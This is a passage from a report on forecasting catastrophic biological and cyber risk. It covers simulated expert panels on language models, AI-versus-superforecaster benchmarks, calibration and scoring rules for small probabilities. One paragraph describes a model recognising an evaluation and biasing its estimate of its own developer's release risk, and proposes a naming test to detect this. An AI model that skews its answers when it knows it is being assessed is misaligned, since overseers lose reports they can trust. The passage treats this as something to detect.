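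The comparisons with human experts gave mixed results. GPT-5.1's estimates of the chance of successfully developing malware differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by 17. The simulated panels did worse on open-ended counts. From a baseline of ten ransomware groups, the median human estimate of how many there would be with the most capable AI was 30. GPT-5.1's estimate was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. The equivalent count in biology is the number of people who would attempt an attack, which is already among the most uncertain inputs in Righetti's model.

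Barrett and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their nine experts with five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies probabilities and quantities, the human experts' answers sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' did. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from a more capable AI, even though they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

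In biology, little exists beyond a prototype. *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) uses one language model to extract chains of events from an American biodefence report and another to assign the probabilities. Marx built the prototype for a weekend hackathon, says he is not an expert on biological risk, and advises against basing decisions on the results. Jackson and colleagues report that even in cyber security, researchers have yet to show that such estimates are accurate in absolute terms.

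For now, simulated experts seem most useful for drafting the many middling probabilities in a model and finding which ones matter. Human experts can then spend their limited time on those and on the counts.

### How well language models forecast

There is far more evidence about ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters.

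By July 2026, the accuracy gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems, including entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The data therefore could not rule out equal accuracy, but they did not establish it either.

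The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to racing against people who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new human round this autumn.

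People have forecast better than bots when both answered the same live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that professional forecasters outscored the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the four gaps could have been due to chance. The professionals still led individual bots in May 2026. The review warns against trusting claims of parity based on questions that have already been resolved, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data or found them through a search. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) makes one such claim, reporting that its system scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters.

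Another difficulty is that ForecastBench supplies the market price for questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that by August no entrant had reliably beaten that price, so a system that copied it would have matched the best entrants. Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, suspects that some entrants do copy live prices. An analyst estimating the risk of a catastrophic epidemic has no dependable market price to copy.

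These results don't show whether a language model can distinguish a 0.3% probability from a 1% probability. The institute's July results have no separate figure for forecasts below 1%, and confusing the two probabilities barely changes an average Brier score. In October 2025, the gap in Brier score between the best model and superforecasters was about 400 times the expected penalty for reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.3%.

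### Stated probabilities, repeated answers and token probabilities

A language model's stated probability is the figure it writes, such as "0.3%". If an analyst asks the same question many times, the figure will vary, and the spread of the answers shows how consistent the model is. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model calculates internally for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

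People easily mistake the spread of answers across repeated runs, and the model's internal probability of writing a given answer, for confidence in the forecast. If a model writes "0.3%" in 95 of 100 runs, the spread is tiny and its internal probability of writing that answer is about 95%. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that 0.3% is correct, because a model that had memorised a wrong figure would be just as consistent.

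Some analysts restrict a model to answering "yes" or "no" and use the token probability of "yes" as the forecast. This forecast may differ from the model's stated probability, and it also needs to be checked against outcomes. Counting the "yes" answers over repeated runs is impractical for rare events, because hundreds of runs might not produce a single "yes".

When questions have resolved, analysts can use them to correct a model's habitual errors. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a stated probability *p* into a corrected probability *q*:

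ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*.

The analyst chooses the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the resolved questions. If *a* is above 1, the correction moves forecasts away from 50%, and if *a* is below 1, it moves them towards 50%. Changing *b* moves all the forecasts up or down. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

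The correction is much less certain for small probabilities. Suppose that an analyst has resolved questions with forecasts between 10% and 90%, and that they show only that *a* is somewhere from 0.8 to 1.2, with *b* at zero:

| Value of *a* | A forecast of 10% becomes | A forecast of 0.3% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.7% | 0.95% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1.2 | 6.7% | 0.09% |

The uncertainty about *a* changes the first forecast by a factor of about two and the second by a factor of ten. Even these factors assume that the same formula holds below 10%, which can't be checked against the resolved questions. A model might be slightly overconfident about elections and still give 0.3% for an epidemic because that number appeared in its training data or input.

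Tournaments also encourage bot makers to limit how low or high their forecasts can go, which is harmful when estimating small probabilities. According to the same review, 38% of the winning bot makers in one Metaculus tournament set such limits, and the winners who did so tended to score higher. The limits reduce the damage when a bot misreads a question, but a bot with a 1% minimum can't forecast 0.3% even when the evidence supports it.

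### Checking a simulated panel

Personas played by the same model share its errors, so they can agree closely and still be wrong. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the personas were only 0.5 points apart, but the models were still 4.4 apart. Adding personas helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. If the errors of *n* personas have a pairwise correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are equivalent to 1.2 experts and a hundred to 1.25. An analyst can test for shared errors by running the panel on models from several developers and comparing their first-round answers. If the models differ more than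 the personas do, the analyst should report the range across models. The true uncertainty is probably wider still, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

A model may also repeat a published figure and write new reasons for it. The 0.3% and 1.5% from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, for example, are easy to find online. An analyst can check for this by changing the event so that the published figure no longer fits, such as by asking about 10,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths, over one year and over five. The probability should fall as the death toll rises and increase with the length of the period. If the model answers 0.3% every time, it is repeating the published figure. Lorenz and Fritz used a more direct check, asking their models to recall one benchmark's results without any evidence. The errors were about three to four times as large as the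 panel's, so memory alone could not explain the panel's accuracy. For biological risk, an analyst could also use a model trained before the survey appeared, with web search turned off.

Small ambiguities in wording can cause large errors. According to the ransomware worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment among them is $550,000. When asked for the average ransom, the human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording explicit, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. This misreading lowered the starting figure by 70%, so it may explain some of the low quantities that Barrett and colleagues found.

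The discussion round made this error worse. One Opus 4.1 persona had read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its answer to $275,000 after the mediator's summary called it notably high. Opus 4.1's written explanations didn't mention the multiplication, which appeared only in the reasoning it produced before answering. An analyst should therefore keep the first-round answers, ask each persona to restate what it is estimating, and phrase the question in several ways, including as odds. If the answers differ by more than a small factor, the analyst should fix the wording before using the number.

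Language models may also refuse to answer biological questions. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a question about the chance that an attack succeeds can resemble one. Refusals are easier to notice than vague or exaggerated figures, or than an analyst's decision to discard the refusals and keep only the answers to more mildly worded versions. To test for these problems, the analyst can ask historical questions with known answers, such as what share of individuals' attempts to acquire biological agents succeeded in the database that Righetti used, and then ask for the equivalent shares for other weapons. If the refusals or large errors occur mostly on the biological questions, the model's safeguards may be distorting its estimates.

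A developer might also use a model to assess the risk of its own release. Jackson and colleagues call this "epistemic circularity", and warn that more capable models may recognise an evaluation and bias their answers. The developer can also try many prompts and publish the lowest result, so it should fix the prompts in advance. To test for bias, an analyst can describe the new model by its test scores and safeguards, and ask for the risk three times, using its real name, a rival's name and no name. Deleting the name from an ordinary question would not be a fair test, because the benchmark experiments showed how much accuracy depends on knowing which system is involved. Another developer's model or a human panel should assess the release if the estimate is lower under the real name.

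## Scoring forecasts when the probabilities are small

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, which lets people compare human forecasters, simulated panels and risk models on the same questions. For yes-or-no questions, most organisers use the Brier score or the logarithmic score. If *p* is the stated probability of the event, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

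Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²,

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened).

The probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome is *p* if the event occurs and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. Lower is better for both scores, and organisers average them over many questions. *RCProb* (2026) points out that some researchers add the squared error for the event to the squared error for its absence, which doubles the Brier score. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 by the formula above and 0.5 by the doubled one, so published Brier scores are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

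### Why honest answers get the best expected score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some rules that look fair are not proper, such as a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an epidemic has a 1% probability expects a penalty of 0.01 × (1 − *p*) + 0.99 × *p*, which equals 0.01 + 0.98*p*, so she does best by reporting zero instead of 1%.

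Squaring the difference removes this incentive. If she believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Her report, *p*, doesn't affect *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*. Any other report adds (*p* − *q*)² to her average penalty.

Her expected log score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope as *p* changes is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it. The expected score is therefore again lowest at *p* = *q*.

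Seismologists, who also forecast very rare events, have sometimes used an improper rule called the parimutuel gambling score, in which forecasters bet against one another and divide the stakes. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that the score is improper when three or more forecasters compete. Even with two, it can favour the worse forecast if organisers rank everyone by their score against a fixed reference forecast. If the true probability is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 0.1%. Organisers who pay panel members for beating the rest of the panel could create the same incentive to misreport.

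### Telling 0.1% from 1%

The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters most for small probabilities:

| | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if nothing happens | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Log score if nothing happens | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Log score if the event happens | 6.9 | 4.6 |

If one forecaster gives an event a 1% probability, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score is only about 2% worse than the first's, but the second's log score is 50% worse.

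If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who reports 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 and an expected log score of 0.056. Reporting 0.1% instead adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier score and 0.014 to the expected log score. The tenfold error therefore makes the expected Brier score less than 1% worse and the expected log score 25% worse.

The log score also penalizes overestimates less than underestimates. If the true probability is 0.1% and the forecaster reports 1%, the Brier penalty is still 0.000081, but the log penalty is 0.0067, about half the penalty for reporting 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes this asymmetry as a penalty for overconfidence in the likely outcome.

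In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. In one of his examples, an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and one forecaster says zero while another says 1 in 400. The forecaster who says zero gets the better expected Brier score, even though she has called a possible event impossible. This happens whenever the other forecast is more than twice the true probability, as Serafini and colleagues also note. They would keep the Brier score as an option, though, and choose between scoring rules according to how much harm overconfidence would do.

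Neither the Brier score nor the log score always favors the forecast that leads to the better decision. The hypothetical safeguard from earlier in the report is worth buying if the annual risk exceeds 0.3%. If the true risk is 0.4%, a government should buy it. A forecast of 1% leads to that decision and a forecast of zero does not, yet zero has the better expected Brier score. The log score favors the 1% forecast. If the true risk is 0.2%, the government should not buy the safeguard, so a forecast of 0.05% is more useful than one of 0.4%. The log score favors 0.4% in this case, while the Brier score favors 0.05%.

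No general-purpose scoring rule will match every decision, and Jewson recommends such rules only for users who can't specify their decisions in advance. Users who can should compare the losses that would have followed from acting on each forecast. A published estimate of epidemic risk has many users with different thresholds, and for them the log score seems the better default, because a difference between 0.1% and 1% can change what they should do. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who wants to separate very low probabilities from extremely low ones. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), a defence of superforecasting research by some of the people who led it, also mentions the log score as suitable for rare disasters.

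### The cost of saying zero

Under the log score, a forecaster who says zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, and her average stays infinite however well she forecasts afterward. People often say zero. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that 19% of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 2011 to 2015 were exactly 0% or 100%. The study relied mainly on the Brier score because using the log score would have meant altering all of these forecasts.

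*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that capping the penalty makes the scoring rule improper. For example, if the rule treats any probability given to the actual outcome as at least 0.1%, the penalty can never exceed 6.9. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.2% then expects a penalty of 0.0144 if she reports 0.2%, but only 0.0138 if she reports zero. Zero is the best report for any belief below about 0.27%, which would include Righetti's 0.15% baseline for lone attackers.

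A safer approach is to set a minimum probability, such as 1 in 1,000,000, and raise any lower answer to that minimum before scoring, whether or not the event happens. This limits the penalty for saying that a rare event won't happen to 13.8, and forecasters who believe the probability is above the minimum still do best by reporting it honestly.

### Splitting the Brier score

An average score doesn't reveal whether a forecaster is badly calibrated or merely uninformative. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates the two. Sort *N* forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ forecasts of *p*ₖ, and the event happens in a share *f*ₖ of them. If *f* is the share of all *N* events that happen, then

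average Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

The first sum is calibration error. The second sum, which lowers the score, is discrimination, or how far the forecaster has separated likely cases from unlikely ones. The remainder, *f*(1 − *f*), is unavoidable uncertainty, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

Take forecasters A and B from the start of the report, who are both perfectly calibrated. A says 0.3% every year, while B says 0.1% in six years out of seven and 1.5% in the seventh. Over a very long run their scores would be:

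| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Unavoidable uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.002991 | 0.002991 |
| B | 0 | 0.000024 | 0.002991 | 0.002967 |
| B, with every forecast multiplied by ten | 0.002673 | 0.000024 | 0.002991 | 0.005640 |

Multiplying B's forecasts by ten nearly doubles her Brier score (lower is better), though she still distinguishes dangerous years from safe ones equally well. That ability improves her Brier score by less than 1% but her expected log score by 12%.

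A's score of 0.003 might look superb to someone used to elections, but A has only repeated the long-run average. Weather forecasters correct for this with a skill score, which *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* applies to a play-money prediction market:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (*f*(1 − *f*)).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who always states the base rate has a skill of 0. A scores 0, B scores 0.008, and the exaggerated version of B scores −0.89.

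### Calibration plots

A calibration plot shows the first part of Murphy's formula. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins, such as 1–5% and 5–10%, and plots the share of forecast events in each bin that happened against the bin's average forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation.

When events are rare, chance can hide large calibration errors. Among 100 independent events that each have a 1% probability, none occurs 37% of the time, exactly one occurs 37% of the time, and two or more occur 26% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who assigns 1% to each event will therefore often see none occur. The same result would be unsurprising if the true probability were 0.1%, when it would happen 90% of the time, or 2%, when it would happen 13% of the time. A calibration plot with linear axes puts 0.1% and 1% in almost the same place,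 and one with logarithmic axes cannot show a bin in which no events occurred. A table that gives the number of forecasts and events in each bin is more informative.

Even 10,000 cases may not be enough to show which of two small forecasts is better. Serafini and colleagues used confidence intervals to compare a forecast of 0.1% with one a third as high over that many cases. More than 12 events would favour the higher forecast, fewer than two would favour the lower one, and two to 12 would favour neither. If the true probability were 0.1%, more than 12 events would occur only about one time in five.

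Chance also affects scores on ordinary questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* simulated the outcomes of 64 questions about AI, assuming that the site's average forecasts were perfectly calibrated. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the Brier score was still worse than 0.207, which looks close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

Analysts can also bias a calibration plot by drawing it too early. A question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time but as no only when the deadline passes. Suppose someone makes 2,000 perfectly calibrated forecasts of 1%, half with a one-year deadline and half with a two-year deadline. After a year, about ten of the one-year questions have resolved as yes and 990 as no, while about five of the two-year questions have resolved as yes and none as no. The share of yeses among resolved questions is 1.5%,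 so the forecasts look too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) finds that the same pattern appears in simulations and disappears once every deadline has passed. Analysts can avoid the problem by leaving out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if it has already resolved as yes.

### Ranges and quantities

Many inputs to a risk estimate are quantities, such as the share of novices who will succeed in a laboratory trial, rather than yes-or-no events. Forecasters usually give a range or several quantiles for these. A quantile is a value that the forecaster thinks the truth has a stated chance of falling below. A 90% range runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

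The interval score for a 90% range is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Lower is again better. In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks. Suppose one forecaster had given a 90% range of 10% to 40%. Her range is 30 points wide and misses by 4.8 points, so she would score 30 + 20 × 4.8 = 126. A colleague who gave 2% to 35% would score 33, the width of his range. A range of 0% to 100% would always contain the true value but would score 100.

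The multiplier of 20 makes the rule proper. If a forecaster lowers the bottom of her range by one point, she adds one point to its width but reduces her penalty by 20 points whenever the true value lies below the range. This improves her expected score only if she thinks the chance of such a low value is above 1 in 20, so her best range leaves 5% of her probability beyond each end. For other ranges, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range, or 4 for a 50% range.

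Organisers can also score each quantile separately. If a forecaster gives a value *v* for the quantile with probability *t*, and the true value is *y*, her penalty is *t*(*y* − *v*) when *y* is above *v* and (1 − *t*)(*v* − *y*) when it is below. For a median, *t* is 0.5, so the penalty is half the absolute error. Parry and colleagues used scores for quantile forecasts to identify the most accurate members of their panel.

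These scores are in the units of the quantity being forecast, so averaging an error in deaths with an error in percentage points makes no sense. When the forecasts are of deaths, one outbreak that kills millions would also outweigh every smaller outbreak in the average. Scoring the logarithm of the death toll makes a tenfold error count equally for outbreaks of any size.

### How people misuse scores

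A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers questions about evenly matched elections has an expected Brier score of 0.25. One who answers questions about events with a 1% probability has an expected score of 0.0099, which looks 25 times better but doesn't show more skill. Comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions, or after an adjustment for difficulty. The mix of questions can also affect rankings of AI systems. Some people cited the preliminary ForecastBench table as evidence that AI had caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment objects that the table omits prediction-market questions, and says superforecasters have their widest lead on those. Three of the four Google DeepMind models that had been ahead of the superforecasters' median on that table had fallen behind it by April 2026, as more questions resolved.

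Analysts can also mistake a large number of forecasts for a large amount of evidence. Friedman and colleagues treated their 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people as only 380 observations, because the forecasts covered 380 questions and all forecasts of the same event are scored against the same outcome. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) similarly had to base its calibration plot on the first 48 questions to resolve.

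Different questions can also be correlated. Suppose that a forecaster gives each of ten countries a 1% chance of a severe epidemic next year, and a single pandemic then reaches them all. Her ten log penalties add up to 46, the same as the penalty for one event she had given a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰. But if she had expected any pandemic to reach all ten countries, she gave this outcome a probability of about 1%, and the penalty should be 4.6. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that the sum of log scores measures the probability of the whole set of outcomes only if the events are independent.

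For catastrophic risk, the most important misuse of scoring is rewarding forecasters who assign zero probability to every event. On 100 independent events that each have a 1% probability, such a forecaster has a 37% chance of a perfect score. If exactly one event happens, their average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for a forecaster who correctly said 1% each time. A tournament could easily miss that difference. Under the log score, the average would be infinite for the first forecaster and 0.056 for the second.

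The XPT, the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, had a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur. One unlikely event that did occur was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%, which result in Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 and log scores of 3.8 and 2.5. A no-change forecast of zero would have received a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

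People make the opposite mistake when they look back at forecasts only after a disaster. If nobody checks forecasts in quiet years, a forecaster who always predicts catastrophe is not penalized for her false alarms and looks prescient when a catastrophe occurs. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that this encourages people to exaggerate and makes calibrated forecasts look worse than they were. A fair comparison after an epidemic includes every year for which the forecasters gave a probability.

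### How well calibrated good forecasters are below 5%

The American intelligence tournaments in which superforecasters became known covered more than 400 questions over four years. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the organisers deliberately chose questions whose answers experts put between 10% and 90% likely, because nobody can show skill on questions that are far too easy or too hard. In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested whether the same ways of selecting and training forecasters produce people who are good at judging rare disasters. They expected the benefits to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but did not know how quickly.

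The best indirect evidence comes from a rounding test by Friedman and colleagues. They divided the probability scale into seven equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, so anything from 0% to 14% became about 7%. If forecasters could not tell 2% from 12%, this would not have made their scores much worse. For superforecasters' forecasts in the lowest bin, rounding made the average Brier score 86% worse and the median 32% worse. It also made the log score 70% worse on average, but that result was not statistically significant.

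Among all forecasters, the same rounding made the average Brier score in the lowest bin only 3% worse and slightly improved the average log score. That suggests many of their lowest forecasts were overconfident, which is a reason to prefer forecasters with good records when the probabilities are small.

The test does not show that superforecasters can tell 0.1% from 1%. The bin is too wide, and about three quarters of all forecasts in the data were multiples of five percentage points. The questions also closed an average of 76 days after each forecast, and an event may be easy to rule out when little time remains.

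Checking directly whether small probabilities are calibrated would take far more questions than the 380 in the tournament data. To estimate the frequency of events to within about 50% either way, an analyst needs roughly 16 of them to occur. That would take about 1,600 independent questions with forecasts of 1%, or more than 5,000 with forecasts of 0.3%. If all 380 tournament questions had been about events with a 1% probability, about four of the events would have happened.

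## What years without an attack and earlier forecasts can show

There will never be thousands of resolved forecasting questions about catastrophic epidemics, but each year without such an epidemic provides a little evidence about the risk. Several older forecasts about terrorism and biological weapons have also passed their deadlines, and their outcomes provide some evidence too. Both kinds of evidence can rule out some extreme estimates, but neither can distinguish between the estimates that people argue about today.

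### How much a quiet year is worth

Suppose that 25 years pass without the event and that the annual probability *p* is the same in each of them. The chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^25. An analyst can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113,

or about 11% a year. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 12%. Twenty-five quiet years are therefore good evidence against an epidemic every five years but not against one every 20. The bound is about 38 times the 0.3% that experts gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. Bringing it down to 1.5% would take 198 quiet years, and bringing it down to 0.3% would take almost 1,000.

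Zero events can give an upper bound, but to get an estimate, an analyst must also assume something about what was likely before the data arrived. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule amounts to adding one imaginary year with the event and one without, which gives 1/27, or 3.7% a year. Adding half of each instead gives 1.9%, and adding a hundredth of each gives 0.04%. These estimates use the same data and differ only because of the analyst's assumption.

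It is more useful to ask how far the quiet years favour one estimate over another. The answer is the ratio between the probabilities that the two estimates gave to what happened:

| Quiet years | Chance if the risk is 0.3% a year | Chance if it is 1.5% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.01 |
| 25 | 93% | 69% | 1.35 |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 3.4 |
| 247 | 48% | 2.4% | 20 |

The number of quiet years needed to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1 is

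*n* = ln 20 / (ln 0.997 − ln 0.985) = 247.

Someone who thought the two estimates equally plausible 25 years ago should now give the lower one a probability of about 57%. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate, 1.5%, by 5 to 1, enough to cancel the evidence from 133 years without one.

### Why the real record is weaker

These calculations assume that the analyst knows how many events there were. Scientists still dispute the origin of Covid, and if it came from a laboratory, the past 25 years contain one human-caused epidemic with far more than 100,000 deaths. One event in 25 years favours 1.5% over 0.3% by 3.7 to 1, whereas no events would favour 0.3%. An analyst who counts only deliberate attacks can exclude Covid, but then the result applies only to attacks.

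The calculations also assume that the risk is constant. Years before capable language models existed are evidence about the baseline risk but provide almost no evidence about the risk with AI. OpenAI's o3 model met the condition attached to the 1.5% forecast by April 2025, so by October 2026 that forecast could have applied for about 18 months. Eighteen months without an attack favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 1.02 to 1.

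The annual risk of an epidemic can become high during a long period without one. Suppose the risk started at 0.01% and doubled every three years. In the 25th year it would be 2.6%, higher than almost any estimate in this report, yet the chance of getting through all 25 years without an epidemic would be 88%.

Analysts could learn more from failed attempts than from years without an attack, if they knew how many attempts there had been. If ten people have seriously tried to start an epidemic and all of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds is 26%. If 100 have tried and all failed, it is 3%. Some attempts never become public, and an attacker who gives up early may leave no trace. Even a full count would include both incompetent attackers and the few who might have succeeded.

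Prevention causes a different problem, because a correct warning can look wrong if people act on it. If an adviser correctly puts the risk of an attack over the next decade at 40%, and the government responds with measures that cut it to 5%, the decade will probably pass without an attack. That outcome would favour a rival's forecast of 1% over the adviser's 40% by 1.65 to 1 (99% to 60%), although the rival was wrong. Making a separate forecast for each policy would avoid this.

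### JASON's objection and its proposed way round

In 2009 the US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, whether models could anticipate catastrophic terrorism. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) answers that it is "simply not possible to validate" predictive models of rare events that have not occurred, and that nobody should rely on unvalidated models. Even if someone had the correct model, nobody would know it was correct until it was too late to act on it.

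JASON proposes to get around this problem by studying events that happen often. A researcher would first build a model that predicts small events and check it against them. The model would also have to specify how the frequency of events changes with their size, so that the researcher could extend it to sizes nobody has seen. Finally, the researcher would need a reason to believe that small and large events have the same kinds of causes. JASON concedes that their causes may differ, and that nobody could discover this from the data, for the same reason that nobody can validate a model of rare events alone.

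Seismologists already work this way. They can't predict a particular earthquake, but they know from many small ones that earthquakes one point higher on the Richter scale are about ten times rarer. Insurers and the people who write building codes use the resulting probabilities. But seismologists still disagree about whether the largest earthquakes have the same physical causes as small ones.

JASON's advice is somewhat less negative than Aftergood (2009) suggests in *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events*, which summarises it as discouraging attempts to predict extreme terrorism. JASON wants research on small, testable parts of the problem, and it accepts "insight models", which help experts organise their thinking and find gaps in their knowledge. By that standard, Righetti's model of lone attackers is useful for insight, but its final probability has not been validated. JASON also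 rejects the argument that an urgent threat justifies using untested models. That is persuasive as a rule for science but harder to apply to a company that must decide this month whether to release an AI model.

### Estimating large attacks from smaller ones

JASON tried the method on terrorism, using a curve that Aaron Clauset and colleagues had fitted to the death tolls of 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006. The curve is a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power −1.38. Attacks that kill at least 100 people are therefore about 24 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 24 times rarer again.

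On this curve, the chance that a deadly attack kills at least 2,749 people, the recorded toll in New York on 11 September 2001, is about 1 in 35,000. Over 9,101 attacks, the expected number of attacks that large is 0.257, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.257), or 23%. The New York attack was therefore not especially unlikely given how many attacks there were, even though it stands out on a list of death tolls. Assuming about 240 deadly attacks a year, JASON put the chance of another on that scale within ten years at about 7%.

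Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, made the same kind of estimate with more attention to its uncertainty. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack, after which the largest death toll was about 500. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks and fitted a curve to the larger death tolls in each, to see how much the estimate depended on a few big attacks. They also tried three shapes of curve, because all three fit attacks with at least ten deaths about equally well but fall at different rates beyond the observed sizes.

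| Shape of curve | Chance of an attack as large as New York's, 1968–2007 (90% interval) | Forecast for 2012–2021 with 400 deadly attacks a year | With 2,000 a year | With 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When they also estimated the size cutoff for large attacks from the data, the power-law estimate rose to 35%, so their headline range is 11% to 35%. That range covers only the central estimates. The 90% interval around the 35% estimate runs from 18% to 67%, and fitting separate curves for different weapons raised the central estimate to 56%.

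The forecasts depend even more on the number of attacks than on the shape of the curve. JASON's 7% and Clauset and Woodard's 46% come from nearly the same power law. The main difference is that JASON assumed 240 deadly attacks a year, while Clauset and Woodard assumed 2,000 in their middle scenario, after a surge in attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan. These statistical forecasts therefore also depend on a judgement about how much terrorism there will be.

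No single attack between 2012 and 2021 seems to have reached the threshold. In the middle scenario, the power law gave a decade without such an attack a 54% chance, and the log-normal curve gave it 81%. The outcome favours the log-normal curve by 1.5 to 1, which is too little evidence to choose between them.

### Whether the method carries over to epidemics

Extending JASON's curve to 100,000 deaths gives an annual probability of about 0.005% if there are 240 deadly attacks a year, and about 0.04% if there are 2,000. The experts' 0.3% is about 60 times the lower figure and eight times the higher one. Part of the gap is because the experts' estimate also covers accidents and attacks by states. The curve is also a poor guide to epidemics, because most of the large attacks it is based on used explosives, fire or firearms.

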